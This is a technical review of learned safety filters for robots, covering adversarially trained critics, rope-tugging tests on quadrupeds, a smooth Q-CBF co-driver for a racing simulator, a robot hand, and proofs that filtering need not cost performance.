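The rollout has an advantage over the critic because only the disturbance is a guess. The robot will use the same safety policy, and the simulator reproduces its motion closely. If the simulated robot falls, the filter has found a permitted sequence of pushes that the safety policy can't handle. If it doesn't fall, the filter has shown only that one learned adversary couldn't make it fall. A warning is therefore more trustworthy than an approval, but the safety theorem for filters depends on trustworthy approvals.

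In simulations with different horizons, the filter had no failures, even when each match lasted only ten steps. It intervened more often in shorter matches because the robot had less time to reach a stance. A filter that only required the robot not to fall during the match became less safe as matches got shorter, and with the shortest matches it did worse than the task policy alone.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies the same idea to a harder movement, a Go2's jump across a 25 cm gap. It points out that an ordinary reach-avoid policy is not guaranteed to stay safe after it reaches its target. With an ordinary reach-avoid filter, the robot often reached the far side but was vulnerable to falling on landing or soon after. A filter whose value function also required continued safety had a significantly higher success rate. In simulation, a learned adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 N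 during these jumps.

### Tugging on real quadrupeds

To test the gameplay filter, a person pulled the S40 with a rope while it walked towards a goal. In separate runs, the robot crossed a slope and two foam mounds, although it had trained only on flat ground. It had no camera or lidar. The task policy was a hand-designed gait. The critic filter in the table used a learned critic with a tuned threshold.

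| | Task policy alone | With critic filter | With gameplay filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging runs without a fall | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 6 of 16 | 22 of 28 | 53 of 56 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 N withstood | 1 of 5 | 10 of 15 | 33 of 35 |
| Weakest peak force in a failed run | 41.4 N | 40.0 N | 52.7 N |
| Terrain runs without a fall | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Time to cross the terrain | 16.4 s | 33.5 s | 41.2 s |

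The gameplay filter never failed at a force below the 50 N limit from training. It was active 17% of the time during the tugging runs and 19% on the terrain. The extra safety slowed the robot considerably, and crossing the terrain took two and a half times as long as in the task policy's successful runs. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not repeat identical tugs, so the comparison between methods is rough.

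For the Go2, the researchers changed the robot model and added foot-contact sensors as inputs, but kept every training setting. Using a hand-designed gait with the filter, the robot stayed up in eight of ten runs, including all five in which the force stayed within 50 N. Both falls involved forces above 104 N, though the robot withstood 215 N in one successful run. Without the filter, it fell in all ten runs. With the manufacturer's walking controller, it stayed up in seven of ten, so the filter made the hand-designed gait about as robust as a commercial controller in this test.

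Another test on the S40 compared the safety policies themselves. The policy trained against an adversary withstood tugs of 100 to 150 N, depending on their direction. A policy trained on the same reach-avoid game with random forces withstood only 43 to 72 N. Nguyen and colleagues explain that random forces become exponentially less likely to include the worst one as the number of disturbance variables grows.

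The team also used SAC to train policies on sparse labels of 1 in the target set, −1 for a fall and 0 elsewhere. These policies made the real robot flip over almost immediately, before anyone pulled the rope. So did an ISAACS policy trained only to avoid falling. The policy for this robot evidently needed both a graded margin and a stable stance to aim for.

### An attacker trained against the finished filter

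Nguyen and colleagues trained a new attacker in simulation against each finished controller, because people pulling a rope do not look systematically for a robot's weak points. They then tested every controller against every attacker from the same 1,000 starting states. The table shows how often the robot avoided failure.

| Controller | Random forces | Attacker trained on critic filter | Attacker trained on gameplay filter |
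|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety policy alone | 88% | 44% | 17% |
| Critic filter | 86% | 44% | 10% |
| Gameplay filter | 84% | 45% | 3% |

All three safety methods look good under random forces, with only small differences between them. The gameplay filter failed in 97% of games against its own attacker. The safety policy without a filter did somewhat better against the same attacker, which suggests that the attack also exploits the moments when the filter lets the task policy act.

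This result is better evidence of how robust the filter is than the hardware runs, because the new network found permitted attacks that the filter's own adversary had missed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that they have no strong theoretical guarantee that the training converges. They advise against relying on the filter alone in a system whose failure would be unacceptable.

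### How MAGICS makes the training converge

Adversarial training can fail to converge even when each network improves against its current opponent, as the one-variable example of the H-infinity game showed. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) redesigned the updates so that they provably converge, at least from a good starting point. It treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which whoever moves first must allow for how the others will respond. The critic moves first, the controller second and the disturbance last.

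The disturbance needs time to respond, so it learns $\tau$ times as fast as the controller. A small example shows why this matters. Let the controller have one weight $\theta$, the disturbance one weight $\psi$, and the score be

$$J(\theta,\psi)=\tfrac12\theta^2+2\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2.$$

The controller is trained to raise the score and the disturbance to lower it. For any $\theta$, the disturbance's best response is $\psi=-2\theta$, which leaves a score of $-1.5\,\theta^2$, so the best weight for the controller is $\theta=0$. If both follow their gradients at the same rate, however, the two weights circle the point $\theta=\psi=0$ and move slightly further away with every step. If the disturbance learns four times as fast as the controller and the steps are small, the weights spiral in towards that point.

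The critic's update also takes the responses into account. An ordinary critic reduces its prediction error $L$ as if the two policies were fixed, although a change in the critic's weights $\omega$ will change what both policies learn. MAGICS uses the total derivative:

$$\frac{dL}{d\omega}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega}+\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\omega}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\psi}$$

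Here $\theta^*$ and $\psi^*$ are the policies' best responses to the critic. The algorithm finds their derivatives from the condition that, at a best response, neither policy can improve by a small change. This requires second derivatives with respect to all the network weights. In the SAC version, the exact calculation takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary update, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation that takes 1.8 times as much.

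They prove that training converges to a local equilibrium with probability one if the networks start close enough to it, $\tau$ is large enough, the critic's learning rate shrinks relative to the controller's, and the errors in the estimated gradients average to zero. The approximate second derivatives do not guarantee the last condition. Points where the gradients vanish but that are not equilibria are unstable when $\tau$ is large enough, so a small perturbation moves training away from them.

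In simulation, the benefit of MAGICS depended on the underlying algorithm. When Wang and colleagues built it on A2C, an older actor-critic algorithm, its pendulum controller won 67% to 79% of games against three disturbances, compared with 53% to 60% for the standard version. With SAC, the largest improvement over the standard version was about five percentage points.

A test on a real Go2 compared MAGICS with ISAACS after each had trained for 1.5 million steps, again with forces of up to 50 N. The MAGICS robot stayed up for the full 25-second test under varying tugs that peaked above 120 N, while the ISAACS robot fell under weaker tugs. This single comparison is encouraging, but a person applied the forces by hand, so it does not measure how much the new updates contribute. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) has since used MAGICS to train safety filters for a game between robots with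 62 observed variables and 12 action variables.

### Why a local worst case is not enough

At a local equilibrium, no small change to the disturbance network makes the attack more effective, but a very different attack might still succeed. Suppose a quadruped's fallback policy keeps a margin of 5 cm when the adversary pushes from the front left, and slightly more when the push comes from a few degrees to either side. The gradient then doesn't favor a different direction. If a push from the rear right would reduce the margin to −2 cm, the true worst case is a fall, but training can converge without finding it.

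An error of this kind always makes the robot look safer than it is, because the true worst case for a given fallback policy is the smallest margin that any disturbance can produce. In the example, a filter that simulates only the front-left push computes a margin of 5 cm and lets the robot continue, even though another permitted push could knock it over.

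## Filters that correct actions smoothly: assisted racing and a pushed quadruped

A switching filter leaves the task policy alone until the last safe moment and then overrides it completely. If the task policy is a human driver, this takeover can startle them, and it ignores what they were trying to do. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) instead used a learned safety critic to make small, early corrections, and tested the filter with 83 people in a racing simulator. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added disturbances and tested the method on a simulated quadruped subjected to adversarial pushes. Both filters use a constraint called a Q-CBF, a barrier condition written in terms of the critic's value $Q$ for a state and an action.

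### From a critic to a barrier condition

The barrier filters used to train the G1 humanoid needed a hand-written function $h$ and a formula for how each action changes it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) had already shown how to compute $h$ from a reachability game in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*. But their filter still solved a quadratic program, which requires equations of motion linear in the action and the disturbance.

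A critic makes those equations unnecessary, because it already estimates what an action leads to. Let $V$ be the safety value function that solves the Isaacs equation, and define

$$Q(x,u,d)=\min\big\{g(x),\ V(f(x,u,d))\big\},\qquad V(x)=\max_u\min_{d\in D}Q(x,u,d).$$

The filter looks for the action nearest to the proposed one that preserves enough of the current value:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{d\in D}Q(x,u,d)\ge\beta(V(x))$$

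The designer chooses $\beta$, a continuous, increasing function that is zero at zero and never exceeds its argument, such as $\beta(V)=0.9\,V$. Suppose $V(x)=1$ and the proposed action has a worst-case $Q$ of 0.7. A switching filter allows the action because 0.7 is not negative. The Q-CBF filter corrects it because it requires a $Q$ of at least 0.9.

The cart in front of the wall shows the difference over several steps. Its brakes can guarantee 3 m/s² against the worst disturbance, so its safety value is the distance left after a guaranteed stop, $V=z-v^2/6$. The cart is 10 m from the wall at 7 m/s, the task policy keeps proposing to coast, and the disturbance is always at its worst. With $\beta(V)=0.7\,V$, the two filters brake as follows, in m/s²:

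| Time | Switching filter | Q-CBF filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 s | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 s | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 s | 0 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 s | 4 | 3.4 |

The switching filter alternates between no correction and full braking, the same chatter that occurred with the quadrotor. The Q-CBF filter starts correcting earlier and increases the correction gradually.

The model $f$ appears in the definition of $Q$ but not in the filter, and Q-learning can fit $Q$ from simulated steps alone.

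### Why the filter always finds an action

In the maximal safe set, $V(x)\ge0$. By the definition of $V$, the fallback action's worst-case $Q$ is $V(x)$, which is at least $\beta(V(x))$. The fallback action therefore satisfies the filter's constraint, so the filter has a solution in every state of the set.

Now take any action that satisfies the constraint. Since $Q$ is the smaller of the present margin and the next state's value,

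$$V(f(x,u,d))\ \ge\ Q(x,u,d)\ \ge\ \beta(V(x))\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every }d\in D.$$

The next state is also in the maximal safe set, so the same argument applies there. The value may fall from one step to the next, but the permitted fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the set. This makes $V$ a barrier function for the maximal safe set instead of a smaller, hand-designed one. The constraint also permits everything that the barrier condition allows, because $g(x)$ is never below $V(x)$. $V$ does not have to be smooth, because this step-by-step version uses no derivatives.

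The choice of $\beta$ affects how the robot moves but not whether it is safe. The filter intervenes early and gently if $\beta(V)$ is close to $V$, and only at the edge of the safe set if $\beta(V)$ is close to zero. This holds for the exact $V$ and $Q$, which a trained critic only approximates.

### Training a co-driver

Oh and colleagues built their filter for Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator whose equations they could not access. The driver raced a BMW Z4 GT3 around the Silverstone circuit against a slower Mazda. The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or the nearest opponent, whichever was smaller. The critic and the fallback policy took 133 numbers as input, including the car's recent motion, the curvature ahead and the opponent's position.

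After each reset, the car starts at a standstill on the track, where there is little danger to learn from. Each training episode therefore began with a racing policy that brought the car up to speed. Random actions, or those the critic rated worst, then put the car in danger. These actions often used full throttle, because people tend to brake too late for corners. The safety policy took control and learned only after this. Training took more than three weeks because the simulator runs only in real time.

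This version of the filter has no disturbance, so its constraint is $Q(x,u)\ge0.7\,V(x)$. Thirty times a second, the filter compares 2,000 actions on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback action, and takes the one closest to the driver's that satisfies the constraint. When the team searched all possible actions instead, safety was unsatisfactory because errors in the critic let some bad actions pass the constraint. Restricting the search to the line makes the filter rely on the fallback policy as well as the critic, but the resulting correction may be larger than necessary.

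### What the drivers did and said

The 83 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited at a university. The team assigned 29 to the Q-CBF filter, 29 to a switching filter that used the same critic, and 25 to no filter, keeping average driving experience similar across groups. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, then five more without help. For the middle session, the team told all participants only that they might receive AI assistance, so that believing they had help would not favour one group. Arrows on the screen showed each correction as it happened.

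The Q-CBF filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but it changed the drivers' inputs less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305. Steering, throttle and brake inputs each range from −1 to 1. The table compares the Q-CBF group with the other two groups in the middle session.

| Measure | Against the switching filter | Against no filter |
|---|---|---|
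| Times off the track | no significant difference | fewer |
| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Jerk of the car | lower | no significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | no significant difference | higher |
| Feeling of control | higher | no significant difference |
| Feeling of smoothness | higher | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction | higher | higher |

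Drivers with the Q-CBF filter had almost no failures. The collision result is less clear, partly because unassisted drivers often overtook too fast and left the track before they could hit an opponent. The critic was also trained with ordinary rather than hostile opponents. A filter that allowed for an opponent determined to crash would have made overtaking impossible.

The comparison with the switching filter is the study's strongest result, because the two filters shared one critic and differed only in how they intervened. Drivers felt less in control when the switching filter came on. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise drivers' control or comfort compared with no filter, but they infer this from finding no significant differences between groups of 29 and 25. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for both control and comfort, so a small loss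 in either is possible.

Participants also rated the switching filter as less predictable than the non-existent assistant in the unassisted group. This finding is weak because answers to the two predictability questions hardly agreed.

Lap times did not differ significantly. Only the Q-CBF group averaged under three minutes in the middle session, but both assisted groups slowed again once the assistance ended, while the unassisted group kept improving. If that pattern is real, drivers may have learned to rely on the filter, as policies do when they train with one.

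The researchers chose the factor of 0.7 through their own test drives. They later had an automated driver race with ten factors from 0 to 0.9. Larger factors made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more, and 0.7 scored best when smoothness and small input changes were weighted equally.

### Finding the worst push for every action

If someone may push the quadruped, its filter needs the full constraint, including the minimum over $d$. The filter would then have to search for the worst disturbance separately for each action it considers, which takes too long.

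Adversarial training of the critic, as in ISAACS and MAGICS, already produces a disturbance network. But that network has learned to attack one safety policy, and the filter also has to judge actions this policy would never take. Oh and colleagues therefore train a further network, $\tilde d(x,u)$, which receives the action as well as the state. It learns to minimise the critic's value for actions from many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs. The filter can then check an action with one pass through this network and one through the critic:

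$$Q\big(x,u,\tilde d(x,u)\big)\ge\beta(V(x))$$

This weakens the guarantee, because the exact constraint covers every disturbance in $D$, while the team's guarantee is only local, like the equilibrium that MAGICS finds. The team proves that if no small change to the disturbance network's weights would lower $Q$ in any state, an action that passes against this network also passes against every network close to it.

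### A pendulum with a known answer

On a pendulum, Oh and colleagues could compare the learned function with an exact solution on a grid. The pendulum had to stay within 60° of upright. With $\theta$ as its angle and $\omega$ as its speed of rotation, its motion followed

$$\dot\omega=10\sin\theta+\frac{u}{2}+\frac{F}{2}\cos\theta,\qquad |u|\le20,\quad |F|\le2,$$

where $u$ is the control and $F$ the disturbance. The comparison included two barrier functions written by hand. One came from earlier work that had no limit on the control, so it is not valid here. The other is valid and assumes that the controller always brakes as hard as it can.

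The learned safe set almost matched the maximal one and was much larger than the two sets from hand-written functions. According to the equations, a pendulum passing through the upright position can turn at up to about 3 rad/s and still stop before 60°. The valid hand-written function allows only 0.98 rad/s there, and the other allows 0.5 rad/s.

The team then started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's own set and applied a disturbance computed to be the worst for that filter. None of the three filters let the pendulum fail, so the learned function's advantage here was freedom of movement rather than safety.

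### The pushed quadruped

The main test used a simulated Unitree Go2 with 36 state dimensions. An adversary could push the robot with up to 50 N, as in the gameplay filter's training. A run failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The task policy steered the robot across the map.

Across 50 randomised trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the Q-CBF filter, 38% with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. It also walked forward steadily with the Q-CBF filter. The switching filter made larger changes to the commands and alternated so quickly between the task policy and the fallback policy that the robot often made little progress.

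Oh and colleagues attribute the switching filter's failures to errors in the learned values, made worse by intervening late. If the critic overestimates safety by 0.1, a filter that waits for an estimated value of zero acts when the true value is already −0.1, and no action can then guarantee recovery. The Q-CBF filter relies on a critic with similar errors, but by then it has been slowing the value's decline for many steps and usually keeps the robot further from the boundary of the safe set.

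A small safety threshold, like the one that improved the critic filter on the ISAACS car, might have closed part of the gap.

The Q-CBF filter scored 100% against the same disturbance network that it consults, so it could anticipate the attack. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished filter, which is the test that the gameplay filter almost always failed. Even against the adversary it was tested on, 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

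### What a smooth filter asks of its critic

A switching filter only needs the critic to locate the boundary of the safe set accurately, but a Q-CBF filter also needs accurate values far inside the set, because it compares many actions there. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, identify two ways standard training falls short.

The first concerns the margin. If the margin is +1 in every safe state and −1 in every failure, the value is +1 wherever failure is avoidable, so gentle and reckless actions score the same until one of them makes failure certain. Such a critic gives the filter no signal to intervene early, whatever $\beta$ is. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the dynamics, the steepness of the value function is at most proportional to that of the margin, so a smooth margin gives a smooth value.

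The other problem is that a critic trained only on the fallback policy's behaviour gets little data on the actions it will later have to evaluate. For instance, a robot arm's fallback policy may never pick up an open bag, so the critic has little basis for predicting which ways of lifting it will spill the contents. The remedy is to add steps from the task policy to the training data. With this change and a smoother margin, a real arm completed such a task safely in 80% of runs, compared with 38% for a switching filter.

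### A robot hand that must not drop things

Smooth correction does not require a barrier condition. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, taught a robot hand with 16 joints to turn and shift an object into one commanded pose after another, with the wrist at any angle. Their filter is a network that adds a correction $\delta$ to every action. At each step until the hand drops the object, it earns

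$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,\|\delta\|^2/16}.$$

With $w=0.5$, a step without a correction earns 1, and a step that changes every joint's command by 0.5 earns 0.89. Dropping the object ends the rewards, so the network learns to correct commands when this keeps the object in the hand longer. The weight $w$ is also an input to the network, so the operator can adjust the filter's caution without retraining.

The team tested the real hand on a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck, with 1,200 goals for each combination of sensor and filter. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. When the hand relied on a depth camera at the wrist, the filter cut drops from 88 to 46. Most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass, whose position the network often estimated incorrectly.

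In simulation, Chuang and colleagues compared this network with the racing filter's Q-CBF rule and with a switching filter, both using a critic trained for the purpose. These are some of the results for the rubber duck:

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction, $w=0.5$ | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Q-CBF, $\beta(V)=0.9\,V$ | 87.4% | 6.6% |
| Q-CBF, $\beta(V)=0.95\,V$ | 82.0% | 4.8% |
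| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The Q-CBF again did better than switching, but at a similar drop rate it reached nine percentage points fewer goals than the learned correction. Chuang and colleagues suggest that drops are hard to foresee because an object in an apparently stable grasp can slip after a barely visible change in a finger's motion. A critic may therefore not detect the danger in time, whereas the correction network adjusts every action slightly. The comparison covers only one object, and the correction network had an advantage because its own critic used exact simulator data during training.

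The correction network has no monitor and no safety theorem, even in principle. It also works only with the object and the task policy it was trained on, so it lacks the main convenience of a safety filter. It could interfere with tasks unlike those it was trained on. For example, the hand picked up the duck and set it upright in seven of ten attempts without the network, and in three of ten with it.

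## Whether a filter costs performance: a benchmark car and a quadruped against a human

Filters often reduced the robot's performance in the earlier experiments. The drone flying a figure eight lost a tenth of its return when the filter was added only after training, and the gameplay filter made a quadruped take two and a half times as long to cross rough ground. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues prove that such losses are avoidable in principle, because a policy trained with a permissive enough filter on can do as well as the best policy that never fails. *Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, extends the argument to robots that compete and tests it on a quadruped playing against a human.

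### Why the nearest safe action may be a poor one

A common objection to filters is that a learner cannot find the best behaviour if the filter keeps blocking its actions. Another is that the filter's corrections are poor substitutes for the actions the learner chose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analysed the second problem in filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

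Suppose a robot chooses a speed $u_1$ towards a wall and a speed $u_2$ along it, and the value of an action is

$$Q(u_1,u_2)=-(u_1-3)^2-(u_2-u_1)^2.$$

The robot's proposed action is to move at 3 m/s in both directions, which would take it diagonally towards a doorway. If the filter limits $u_1$ to 1 m/s, the nearest safe action is $(1,3)$, with a value of −8. Slowing down in both directions, to $(1,1)$, would keep the robot on course and give a better value of −4, but the filter picks $(1,3)$ because it measures only the distance to the proposed action.

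For Q-learning, which takes the action with the highest estimated value, Gros and colleagues recommend searching only among the safe actions, which finds $(1,1)$. In policy gradient methods, an update that ignores the filter generally follows a biased gradient, because it credits the policy for changes in its proposed actions that the filter cancels. For a policy that samples its actions, the correct update combines the probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed one.

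Oh and colleagues cite this paper and three others, from 2019 to 2023, as examples of the view that hard safety limits hinder learning. They add a complaint from control engineering that a policy that doesn't account for its filter keeps triggering it and causes chatter, as happened with the quadrotor.

### The filtered decision process

Their answer begins with a strict version of the problem. The robot must maximise its expected discounted return subject to

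$$P\left(x_k\notin F\ \text{for all }k\ge0\right)=1.$$

Task performance is still measured as an average, but the probability of failure must be zero. An algorithm that estimates costs from samples cannot enforce that constraint, so Oh and colleagues enforce it with a filter.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the maximal safe set, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$ contain the actions that are certain to keep the robot in it. A perfect filter $\phi$ turns every proposal into an action in $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$ and leaves proposals that are already safe unchanged. The filtered decision process is what the learner experiences when this filter becomes part of its environment. Its states are those in $\Omega^*$, and its transitions and rewards are

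$$P_\phi(x'\mid x,u)=P\big(x'\mid x,\phi(x,u)\big),\qquad r_\phi(x,u)=r\big(x,\phi(x,u)\big).$$

The learner can propose anything here without causing a failure. The theorem has three parts:

1. If every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, the robot stays there throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one.
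3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, then, when it runs through the same filter, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve in the original problem.

The safety claim follows from the definition of the filter, and the convergence claim holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. To prove the last part, Oh and colleagues compare two recursions. The best value in the filtered process satisfies

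$$V(x)=\sup_{u}\Big\{r\big(x,\phi(x,u)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\mid x,\phi(x,u)\big]\Big\},$$

where $u$ ranges over all actions. The best value among safe policies satisfies

$$V(x)=\sup_{u\in A_{\text{safe}}(x)}\Big\{r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\mid x,u\big]\Big\}.$$

As $u$ ranges over all actions, $\phi(x,u)$ ranges over exactly the safe ones, because the filter makes unsafe actions safe and leaves safe ones unchanged. The two right-hand sides are therefore the same. Each is a contraction, so each equation has only one solution, and the two best values are equal. When the policy later runs through the same filter, it takes the same actions and earns the same rewards as in the filtered process, so it falls short of the best value by at most the same $\varepsilon$.

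At the wall, a learner that trains with the filter in place receives −8 for proposing $(3,3)$ and −4 for proposing $(1,1)$, so it learns to propose $(1,1)$. The loss in the example arises only if the learner optimised its behaviour without the filter. The proof does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes, so it covers abrupt switching filters as well as projections.

### A filter that closes the short route

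The proof requires the filter to permit every safe action. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 100 on arrival, discounted by $\gamma=0.99$ per step. It can take a windy corridor in 20 steps or a sheltered detour in 60. The discounted reward is 82 for the corridor and 55 for the detour.

A perfect filter lets the robot use the corridor if the robot can withstand the strongest possible gust there. A filter designed for gusts twice as strong may block the corridor. The learner then converges to the detour, the best policy the filter allows, which earns 27 less reward than the best safe policy. More training cannot close this gap because the filter never lets the robot through. If gusts that strong do occur, no safe policy can use the corridor, so blocking it does not reduce the reward a safe policy can earn.

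The Q-CBF filter is not perfect in this sense either, because it corrects some actions that would have kept the robot in the maximal safe set. In return, the robot moves more smoothly.

### The benchmark car

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They used its car, which has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it got more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to the line, and it had to remain inside a wall.

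The task policy learned with soft actor-critic (SAC) while one of two filters checked its actions. Both filters used a fallback policy and a safety critic trained by reinforcement learning, because the car's observed variables, 72 in one task and 40 in the other, are too many for a grid. The value-based filter allowed an action if the critic's value for it was above a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car came almost to a stop without a failure. A stopped car stays safe with its motors off, so this filter is valid if the simulation matches the car's motion. That is easy to achieve here because the car is itself simulated.

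For comparison, the team trained one policy with plain SAC, ending each episode at the first violation, and another with CPO, which keeps average cost under a set limit. They ran every method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

With the rollout-based filter, the car never broke a limit in either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because the critic makes errors, but fewer than SAC or CPO did. On Goal, both filtered policies matched the return of plain SAC, while CPO was far behind at 100,000 steps and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving near the wall makes unfiltered learners crash often, so the filter leaves more training time for useful driving. On Goal,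 many direct routes are free of obstacles, so the filter had less to prevent.

The comparison with plain SAC is more informative than the one with CPO, because it uses the same learning algorithm with and without a filter. CPO cannot reuse old data as SAC does, and it had a smaller network, so its slow start is weak evidence about filtering. The violation counts also leave out the training of the fallback policy, which took 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for the Goal task. The team chose the value-based filter's threshold for each task by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations.

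The benchmark's rollout-based filter is also imperfect, because it rejects a safe action whenever its fallback policy cannot stop the car within 100 steps. Nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks, so the filtered policies may fall short of it even though they match SAC. The results do show that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough to keep the policy safe without reducing performance relative to ordinary training.

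### What the theorem assumes about learning

A proof that convergence carries over to the filtered process is useful only if the algorithm converges without the filter. Convergence has been proved for tabular Q-learning and for some actor-critic methods under restrictive conditions, including sufficient exploration, but these proofs do not extend to deep networks in general. The theorem also describes only the end of training, and chatter can make learning much slower without changing the policy the learner eventually reaches.

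Another assumption is that the filter stays the same throughout training. The quadrotor that recomputed its safe set from flight data violated this assumption, because each new set changed the learner's environment.

Even with a fixed filter, the learner can get stuck, as some of the cart-pole learners behind barrier functions did. This can happen because the filter turns many different proposed actions into the same one, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. They compare its effects when the filter is part of the environment, as in the filtered decision process, and when it is a differentiable last layer of the policy.

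They prove that both versions have the same optimal values. But aliasing is worse for the policy version, because the derivative of the projection removes the direction towards the safe actions from the update, however accurate the critic is. In the environment version, an inaccurate critic can help, because it may slope towards the safe actions where the true value is flat.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the control of a building's energy use. With A2C, whose critic estimates only the values of states, the two versions make identical updates, and their results were identical. With TD3, whose critic rates individual actions, the environment version was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the policy version was slightly better. Several training runs with the filter inside the policy did not converge. The analysis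 does not cover PPO or SAC, the algorithms used to train most of the robots described so far.

The usual way to train a policy to account for the filter is to penalise the squared size of each correction, as in the drone and cart-pole experiments. With a perfect filter, this does not change the best achievable return, because the best safe policy can propose its safe actions directly and incur no penalty. However, a policy that still explores at random near the limit does incur penalties, and may learn to stay too far from it. With A2C, the penalty greatly improved the pendulum and quadrotor results. It slightly lowered the return in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles.

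When the projection's derivative removes a direction from the gradient, a penalty in the reward cannot restore it. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a separate critic for the policy version to predict future corrections, and used the critic's gradient at the original proposal. They also tried adding the size of the current correction directly to the policy's loss, which moves proposals only as far as the edge of the set of safe actions. With the better of the two additions, the policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

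### A touchdown game for two quadrupeds

Competition makes the question harder, because the best safe policy depends on what the opponent does. In the game from *Turning Safety into Competence*, two Unitree Go2 quadrupeds start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the robots collide, the one that was closing in faster is at fault, so only that robot loses.

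One player's gain is the other's loss, so the natural goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. A policy's exploitability is how far its result against the opponent best able to beat it falls below the equilibrium result. In the symmetric game, the equilibrium result is zero, so if that opponent wins 60% of games and loses 40%, the exploitability is 0.2.

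According to the theorem, if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a pair of policies is an equilibrium of the filtered game, but one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter leaves that policy's actions unchanged, so the player would gain the same amount by switching in the filtered game. This contradicts the assumption that the pair is an equilibrium of the filtered game.

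The theorem covers only safe policies, so it doesn't apply to an opponent that accepts a one-in-ten risk of falling in order to sprint faster. Such an opponent might win more often than any safe opponent could.

Training takes place in two stages:

1. MAGICS, the adversarial training method, produces a fallback policy and a safety critic, with the opponent trying only to make the robot fail. These form a Q-CBF filter. At each step, the filter searches for a permitted action near the proposed one and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.
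2. The two players learn the game with a form of PPO in which each learns from its own observations. Every action passes through the filter. In about a third of the simulations, a player faces an earlier version of a policy, preferably one that it beats about half the time.

The reward is +1 for a touchdown and −1 for conceding one, plus a bonus for good walking that fades out during training. The policies receive no information about the filter and no penalty when it corrects them. The team saw feints and abrupt turns earlier in training than with the other methods, and attributes this to the filter, which brakes or steadies the robot while it experiments.

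### Training with the filter or adding it later

The comparison methods were designed to learn safety and the game together. Each ended the episode at a violation, subtracted a penalty from the reward, or enforced a limit on safety violations using either CPO or an adjustable penalty (PPO-Lagrangian). The team tested each policy with and without the finished filter. The table also covers an asymmetric game, in which one robot attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out. Each method played 31,200 simulated games of each type.

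| Method | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: games without a violation | Asymmetric: games won | Asymmetric: games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty, filter added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
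| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO, filter added | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
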